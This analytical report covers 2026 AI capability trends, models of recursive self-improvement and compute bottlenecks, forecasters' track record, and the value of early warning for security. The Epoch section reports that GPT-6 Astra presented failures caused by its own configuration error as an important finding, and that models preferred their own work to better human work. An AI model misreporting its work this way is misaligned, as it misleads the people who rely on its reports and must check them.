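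Some skeptics doubt that any of these charts can support a claim about how fast capabilities are growing. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that capability has no interval scale, on which every unit would represent an equal improvement, just as every degree on a thermometer represents an equal change in temperature. A benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. A twofold acceleration on Epoch's index could be smaller or larger on a more accurate scale, which nobody has developed.

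This objection weakens precise statements such as "twice as fast". It is less of a problem for the claim that progress sped up around 2024, since the speed-up appears in both time horizons and the index, which use quite different units. The two measures are not fully independent, though, because they share many models and both favor tasks that a computer can grade. Lewis's objection mostly doesn't apply to milestone rules, because a developer only has to know whether a model is above or below a threshold.

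### When a yearly review is too slow

Even steady growth can leave a yearly review badly out of date. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year, and one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 8. If a review takes three months to write and then stands for a year, its figures are 15 months old by the end, and the horizon has grown by a factor of 4.4 at the slower rate or 13.5 at the faster one.

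Suppose a review finds that the best model has a two-hour horizon and β is 1. The model completes an eight-hour task 20 percent of the time. A year later, the best model's success rate on that task is 45 percent under the slower trend and 67 percent under the faster one. An official who had classified the task as one the best model usually fails would be wrong under the faster trend, even though progress had followed that trend throughout.

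Including a forecast in the review would help, but small differences in the assumed doubling time produce large differences in the result. Over two years, the slower trend gives 11-fold growth and the faster one 64-fold, and the evidence since 2024 has not settled which is closer to the truth. A forecast of average progress also can't show when a model will acquire a particular skill, such as breaking into a network unaided.

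Measuring more often is feasible. METR says evaluating one model typically takes at least one to two weeks, including about 1,000 runs and human checks for cheating. A government body with a few teams like METR's could test every major release within weeks. To test an unreleased model, it would first need the developer to give it access.

### What benchmark trends leave out about real work

METR has always warned against treating its time horizons as a measure of what AI can do in real jobs. Its tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, whereas real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people's opinions. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who need longer than someone who already knows the code. It also found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks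 it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential growth across fields including self-driving and computer use, but the horizons differ widely and the data for many of those benchmarks are weaker.

The November 2026 update tested work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One likely cause is reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check each answer, as in coding and mathematics.

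Companies have begun to publish data on their internal use of AI. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The two statements are compatible because the first describes what the system can do when the task is clear, while the 46 percent figure measures how often it succeeds on the tasks researchers actually give it.

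Naam (2026) makes the strongest use of this data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He converted scores on Epoch's index into time horizons and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability for the best models of September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the horizon in Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times when the same models are compared on both measures. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

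A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but it partly reflects the choice of an 80 percent success rate. OpenAI's agents come close to a 50 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours, so their horizon can be a few hours or a few minutes depending on how often the company's staff can tolerate failure. The 26.7-hour figure is also converted from another index, and it falls in a range where METR does not trust its own direct measurements. Naam also acknowledges the criticism that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible for anyone.

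A gradual rise on a benchmark can also hide a jump in what agents can do in practice. Cotra points out that by March 2026 agents had written a C compiler and done other precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months, far beyond their measured horizons. She also notes that people routinely split year-long projects into pieces of a few weeks. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks and divide up the work themselves, they might handle projects of almost any size, so a gradual rise in the horizon would have led to a very large practical change. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole.

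For a government, the gap between benchmarks and real work matters more for some skills than for others. The trend in coding scores is a poor guide to when AI will run a research program or replace an office's staff. It is a better guide to hacking, because a program can check whether an attack succeeded, so developers can train the skill directly. Criminals can also tolerate a higher failure rate than employers can. An attacker who succeeds once in twenty attempts, and can easily try hundreds of networks, doesn't need to wait for a model that succeeds 80 percent of the time.

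## Whether AI that does AI research could make progress accelerate

If AI systems can do AI research, each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next one. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and the mathematician I. J. Good described a version of it in 1965. It is the main reason to think that AI progress could become much faster than it has been in the past few years. Whether that happens depends on how quickly research gets harder and how much of it needs computing power that automation doesn't supply.

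### The feedback argument

1. AI research is mostly done on computers. Someone thinks of a change, writes the code, runs an experiment and interprets the result.
2. AI systems already do some of this work, and their share is growing.
3. A company can run as many copies of a good AI researcher as its chips allow, which it can't do with a person.
4. More research effort produces better algorithms, so the same chips can run more AI researchers or better ones.
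5. Those systems do more research, and the cycle repeats.

People disagree about how strong this loop is, but few dispute that it exists. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements early, so each new one takes more effort than the last. Progress speeds up only if the supply of AI effort grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

### A simple model

Let S be the software level, meaning how much AI research a fixed stock of chips can do with the best current algorithms. Let I be all the research effort so far. Suppose the two are related by

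S = I^r

where r measures the return on effort. If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles S. If AI does all the research, new effort arrives at a rate proportional to S:

dI/dt = kS

For S to double, effort (I) must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), while the rate at which AI supplies effort doubles. Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2, effort must grow by a factor of 1.78, so each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last. At r = 0.7, effort must grow by a factor of 2.69, so each doubling takes 35 percent longer.

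These differences compound. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | The same length | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 35 percent longer | 7.2 years | 27 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. At r = 1.2 the model also gives infinitely good software after about four and a half years, which is impossible. Algorithms can only get so efficient, so r must eventually fall below 1. The practical question is how much software would improve before then.

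### Published estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that r could well be above 1. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, built a more detailed simulation that also covers the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and the waste from having many researchers work in parallel. They let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Their simulation gave about a 60 percent chance that full automation would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten years.

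That range for r includes both of the cases above, so it does little to settle which is right. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both papers draw heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), so the two are not independent evidence. One of those estimates was an r of about 1.4 for computer vision, which covers a much narrower range of tasks than today's general-purpose models do.

Research staff and computing power grew together for years, so it is hard to tell from the historical data which produced the improvements. If gains attributed to staff came from extra chips, the estimate of r will be too high for a future in which AI labor grows but the number of chips doesn't.

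### The compute bottleneck

The main objection to a runaway feedback loop is that researchers learn by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Automation adds thinking and coding but no chips, so a company with a million automated researchers and the same data center might leave many of them waiting to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on how well extra labor can substitute for compute. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to

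labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute fixed, ten times the labor makes research 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labor makes it 12.6 times as fast. More labor always speeds up research, but less than proportionally. Economists also use formulas in which one input is a much poorer substitute for the other. In one standard version, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, ten times the labor makes research 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of labor can make it more than twice as fast.

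Even the milder formula changes the result of the simple model. With compute fixed, each doubling of S now raises the supply of effort by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46. At r = 1.2 each doubling then takes 22 percent longer than the last, where before it took 11 percent less. For progress to accelerate, r would have to be above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. (An estimate of r that already allows for the compute bottleneck shouldn't be corrected a second time.)

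Supporters of the feedback argument reply that AI systems doing research could get more from each experiment by choosing better ones, catching bugs before a run starts and stopping failures early. They add that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps less if the experiments that matter have to be near the size of the latest models, because those models keep growing.

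Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to test whether labor can substitute for compute in AI research. The two looked like good substitutes when they counted compute in the ordinary way, but poor substitutes when they measured it against the size of frontier models. The sample is too small to show which version is right, and no company had much automated labor in that period.

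Compute is also growing. Kwa estimates that it triples every year, which by the formula above makes research about 1.6 times faster each year without any help from AI. Progress could therefore keep accelerating for some time even if the software loop would stall on its own. This wouldn't support the claim that software alone could sustain the acceleration, because the pace would depend on how fast people can build chips and data centers. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also expects that if AI systems could build their successors unaided, the pace would depend on compute or the discovery of ways to use it more efficiently.

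### Controlled studies of AI's effect on research speed

In the best-known trial, in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took about 20 percent longer with AI, but afterward believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The models were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is little evidence of how AI affects programmers in 2026. The mistaken belief matters more, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

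METR (2026) ran a follow-up trial and found that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some held back tasks from the trial that they would have hated to do by hand. If those are the tasks AI helps with most, the trial will understate AI's benefit.

A newer design avoids this problem by giving every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which means they worked 1.8 times as fast.

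This is a large gain for models released about four months apart. But the study was a pilot with a single task that a computer can score automatically, and AI does best at that kind of work. The study also compares two models with each other, so it doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published more than most companies about AI's role in its work. It reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value.

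Kwa estimated how much research output increases when researchers produce eight times as much code. In a standard economic model, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, their output rises to 8^0.5, or 2.8, times its previous level. The result barely changes under different assumptions about how well extra code can substitute for other work. Kwa settles on about 2.5, partly because AI helps more with unimportant code. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, the figure falls to around 2. Other METR researchers disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

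Putting 2.8 into the formula for labor and compute gives an overall research speed-up of about 1.8 times, which fits Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research.

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview deserves more caution, as it is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which the company used in its February risk report, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, since someone can finish a task much faster without the result being worth much. For example, Kwa describes METR colleagues using AI to build tools they would never have bothered to write by hand.

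Anthropic's tests show a clear gap between Claude's ability to carry out experiments and its ability to choose them. The company asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

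In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

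Anthropic also tested research judgment. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude what to do next. In 64 percent of cases, a separate copy of Claude that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. On 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. So Claude is often useful when a person is going wrong but can't yet replace good judgment, though both tests relied on an AI judge.

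### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do its staff's jobs by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

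A score of 65 percent still means a failed task, because a person has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An AI that makes this kind of error in research can produce a lot of work that someone else has to check. However, Epoch had already dropped one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

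Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

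If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best public model gained 17 points in a few weeks, so the failures may not last long. Epoch is also not a frontier developer, and designing graphics has little to do with training better models. The test is most useful as evidence about research judgment, where its results are consistent with Anthropic's own.

### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's own contribution. It had by then seen far more internal data than any of these studies used. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. But METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

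Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". A model meets it if capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that it was well short of a doubling, but in November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had probably already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

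The timing is also disputed for earlier models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A government that waited for Anthropic to announce the crossing could have learned about it months late, even if the company reported honestly.

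A twofold speed-up could be a one-time gain rather than the start of a runaway loop. If AI took over a large part of research and then stopped improving at the rest, research would become faster and stay at that new speed. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That forecast depends on the compounding, and one estimate of the pace isn't enough to tell whether it is happening. METR (2026) thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. It based that view on what it knew in September, before it had finished the larger assessment.

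### Telling a runaway loop from a stalling one

Several measurements would help distinguish the two:

| Measurement | If the loop is running away | If it is stalling | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for software efficiency to double, after allowing for growth in research compute | Gets shorter each time | Gets longer | Developers; outsiders can make rough estimates from released models |
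| Gain in researchers' output from each new model | Stays large or grows | Shrinks | Developers; METR, from small trials |
| Experiments waiting for chips | The queue stays manageable as AI labor grows | The queue keeps growing | Developers |
| Quality of AI's choice of experiments | Matches the best human choices | Helps mainly when people have gone wrong | Developers |
| Work waiting for human review | Falls without more failures | Piles up | Developers |

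Some signs currently point toward stalling. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff have more new ideas than they can pursue. The company may be able to remove these limits, for instance by having AI review more code, so tracking these measurements over time is more informative than taking any of them once.

The series would have to be long. At r = 1.2, each doubling would take about 11 percent less time than the one before. If the first took six months, the fourth would take 4.2 months and finish 20 months after the start, compared with 24 months under steady growth. METR's interval for the current speed-up at Anthropic runs from 1.3 to 3 times, which is far too wide to detect an 11 percent change. Officials who start measuring only when they suspect runaway progress would have little earlier data to compare with.

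A shared list of research tasks would make the figures easier to compare. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes one modeled on O*NET, an American database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. The paper lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the work with little or no human help. The ratings are Epoch's subjective judgments, and AI might eventually do research in ways that don't match human tasks. But developers could fill in the same list from their usage logs, which would let officials see whether automation was spreading from writing code to deciding what to test.

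*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) suggests a simpler test, under which AI has automated most of a company's research and engineering if losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Only the company can apply this test with any confidence. Because developers also hold most of the data in the table, some proposals call for quarterly disclosure of research automation. Anthropic said its redactions of METR's assessment protected information that could speed up other developers. That reason would apply much less to a confidential report than to a public one.

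## How often AI progress has surprised forecasters

The best way to check whether AI progress outruns expectations is to compare it with dated, numerical forecasts. An outcome is a surprise if forecasters gave it a low probability, such as 10 percent or less. Their forecast has to be recorded in advance, because people easily persuade themselves afterward that they saw something coming.

Steady progress can surprise people too. Time horizons that double every four months grow 64-fold in two years. A forecaster confident that each doubling takes at least five months would expect at most 28-fold growth, and would be surprised even though the growth rate never changed.

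One surprise proves little about a forecaster's skill. Someone who gives a 5 percent chance to each of 100 events should expect about five of them to happen. Repeated errors in the same direction are better evidence of bias.

### Scored forecasts from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172.

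AI did better than most participants expected on three benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects and the reading of long passages. Superforecasters had given the scores that models reached a probability of 9 percent in mathematics, 7 percent on the exam questions and 20 percent on long passages, while experts had given 21, 25 and 44 percent. Both groups were further off on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted high school students. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025, and superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent.

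The superforecasters' four misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because anyone who misjudged the general pace of AI would probably miss all four questions. Multiplying the probabilities they gave yields about 3 in 100,000, but that would be the chance of all four outcomes only if the questions were unrelated.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology does not explain why they underestimated AI progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Individual participants were also no more accurate than a formula that continued the current trend, though this was partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly.

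A group that already expected rapid progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median answers with the actual results.

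| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| Hacking contest tasks (Cybench) | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
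| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2 percent | 0.6 percent |

The survey's worst benchmark forecast was on hacking. Many respondents reasoned that developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Respondents also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI's risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, and it did. Governments want warning about these skills more than about mathematics scores, so these two errors matter more than the accurate FrontierMath forecast.

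Since mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the longest 80 percent time horizon on record was 1.5 hours. Both groups expected the record to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model on April 7, so part of the progress the panelists were forecasting had already happened when the survey opened.

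Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most had been too slow. Todd had told the LEAP panel that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 percent at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists predicted. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025, and it reached 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July. Todd has argued for years that AI could advance quickly and might be inclined to pick examples that fit that view, but the forecasts that proved too slow include Todd's own.

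Some LEAP figures are forecasts of panelists' opinions about AI rather than of AI progress itself. A critical forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), points out that LEAP asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The institute reported the answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. But a panelist who was certain of rapid progress could still give a low share if they expected most other panelists to choose a different description.

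### The mathematical results of 2026

Forecasters made their largest errors on unsolved mathematics problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In September 2026 OpenAI solved a second, which concerns the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of a third, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The proof had passed the checks by the next day (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

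Few forecasters expected AI to solve a Millennium problem as soon as it did. In December 2024, according to Todd, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and 20 percent by 2030. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that even after the Navier-Stokes result, superforecasters gave only a 10 percent chance of another solution by the end of December. It also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

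The wording of the questions explains some of these low numbers. The Clay Institute does not recognize a solution until at least two years after publication. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes how, for this reason, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps to run LEAP, gave a solution only a 2 percent chance by 2027 but a 40 percent chance by 2030. The panel's 20 percent for 2030 is a fairer guide to what experts thought AI could do, and by that measure the Navier-Stokes solution was unlikely but not shocking. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, had a median of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. It requires the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a journal, so Alpöge's collaboration with Claude would not count.

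Recorded expectations about the year's other famous results are vaguer. In the LEAP survey of August and September 2025, one expert wrote that AI could find new results with known techniques, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old open problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July, Claude Fable 5 helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) covers the reaction.

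In October Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions in computer science, using a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. The 3SUM hypothesis held that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis held that finding the shortest route between every two of n points takes about n³ steps. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement reduces the number of steps by roughly 1 percent, ignoring constant factors.

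Researchers had built other results on these two assumptions, so the answer itself was surprising. With the Riemann hypothesis, only the timing was surprising, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true. We can't infer much from these beliefs about what researchers thought AI could prove, or by when, so the dated forecasts about the Millennium problems are a better test of whether AI progress surprised them.

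The forecasters' predictions about solutions were wrong, whether or not people learn much from the proofs. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight, which these do not.

### Predictions that came too early

The opposite error is common in public statements by prominent people. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from a small site, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and judged four of them wrong:

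- Radiologists would become obsolete.
- AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025.
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so their 20 percent success rate is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts are in general. The prediction about code was also less wrong than it looks, at least at Anthropic, where Claude had written more than 80 percent of merged code by May 2026.

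State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) gives a longer record from an annual industry review. Of the 59 predictions in its 2018 to 2024 editions, 31 came true, 8 came partly true and 20 failed. Only 2 of its 10 predictions from 2025 came fully true. Because the predictions are about unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, a success rate of about half is respectable.

AI often changes daily life more slowly than its abilities suggest. Self-driving cars provided about 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median LEAP expert forecast 7.3 percent for 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland forecast 2.2 percent, which would require it to double every year, and suggested that AI's capabilities grow faster than people put them to use. Companies have to build the cars and then deal with regulators in one city after another.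 The ride-hailing question hasn't resolved yet, but the AI Digest respondents have already overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three.

Todd notes that AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, and most forecasters had expected none that soon. AI revenue, however, grew even faster than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd reports that events overall have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

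### Whether forecasters are biased or only uncertain

Forecasters are usually well calibrated, meaning that events they call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that an analysis of about a million resolved questions found good calibration overall but systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because top forecasters have underestimated it every year, although some experts deny there is a problem.

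Todd attributes the early errors more to uncertainty than to prejudice. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the speed-up of 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible hedge, but it made a whole set of forecasts too low when the faster trend continued. Todd also read raw benchmark scores too literally, treating a rise from 2 to 4 percent as a small step when it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

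Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterward. The 5 and 10 percent forecasts about Millennium problems in 2026 are harder to excuse, since superforecasters made them after more than a year of visibly fast progress. Bias seems the better explanation, at least in mathematics. But officials shouldn't shift every AI forecast earlier, because that would make forecasts of AI's social effects worse.

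### What developers knew about their own progress

Developers' predictions were often closer than outsiders'. At the start of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company might solve a Millennium Prize problem within a year and a half. OpenAI solved one first, about 20 months later. *An AI human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem*, a rough transcript in a personal archive, records an informal exchange in which Vlad Tenev, a founder of the mathematical AI company Harmonic, and a colleague guessed 2026 for Navier-Stokes and 2029 for the Riemann hypothesis.

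Company leaders also made three of the four failed predictions on the AI Forecast Ledger's list. Todd's rule of thumb is that things they expect in six months tend to take six to 18 months. A few good guesses do not prove that the leaders used private information, because optimists look well informed whenever progress is fast.

Outsiders have trouble using these predictions because executives benefit from excitement about their products. LEAP panelists who thought a Millennium Prize solution was likely often cited Hassabis's remark as strong evidence, while those who thought a solution was unlikely mostly ignored the remark or dismissed company statements. A confidential report of a measured result, with a penalty for false statements, would be easier to believe than a remark in an interview.

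### Whether better forecasts could replace reports

Good forecasts are becoming easier to get. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. An agency could soon ask for thousands of forecasts a day. But Alexander reports that AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI progress. They were also worse, at least until about a year ago, at conditional questions, such as what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy.

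Even an excellent forecast gives only a probability. If officials put a 5 percent chance on a model acquiring a dangerous skill this year, preparing for it now is worthwhile only if preparation would prevent losses more than 20 times its cost. Once a developer reports that a model has the skill, preparation is worthwhile if the losses it would prevent exceed its cost. Forecasts are more useful for deciding which skills to test for and what to prepare before any report arrives.

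Reports would also improve the forecasts, though perhaps only modestly. The AI Digest survey gave respondents a combined revenue figure of $4.7 billion for the three AI companies, which relied on OpenAI numbers that were several months old. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Respondents who assumed threefold growth from that figure would have forecast $19.2 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, so current data would have closed about a fifth of the gap. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, while many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

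## What early warning is worth for security

A report that a model can break into networks helps only if someone can put a defense in place before attackers gain the same ability. Some defenses take days and others take most of a year, so a month of warning can be plenty for one threat and nearly useless for another.

### What a government can do with warning time

The quickest step is to limit who can use the model. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026, at the US administration's request, OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 first to partners the government had approved. Officials can also help the developer guard the model's weights, but that work has to start earlier because a thief who has copied the weights can ignore any limits on access.

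Officials can brief the people who run banks, hospitals and power plants. Those operators can then tighten default settings, require a second proof of identity at login and keep logs that reveal an intruder. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update on its program for finding software flaws, recommended these steps because they don't depend on any single repair arriving in time.

Repairs are slower because someone has to find each flaw, write a correction (a patch) and install it on every affected machine. Vaccines and drugs take even longer.

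Suppose repairs take R days, and attackers match the new ability A days after the model's release. If defenders learn of the ability N days before release and start work at once, their systems are exposed for

E = R − A − N

days, or not at all if the result is negative. As an illustration, let repairs take 120 days and let attackers catch up after 90. Defenders who hear at release are exposed for 30 days. Those who hear 30 days earlier finish on the day the attackers catch up, so they have no exposure.

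Notice 30 days before release still helps when repairs are slower. If repairs take 240 days, it cuts exposure from 150 days to 120. But if officials take 30 days to tell anyone who can make repairs, defenders are no better off than if they had heard at release.

### Claude Mythos Preview

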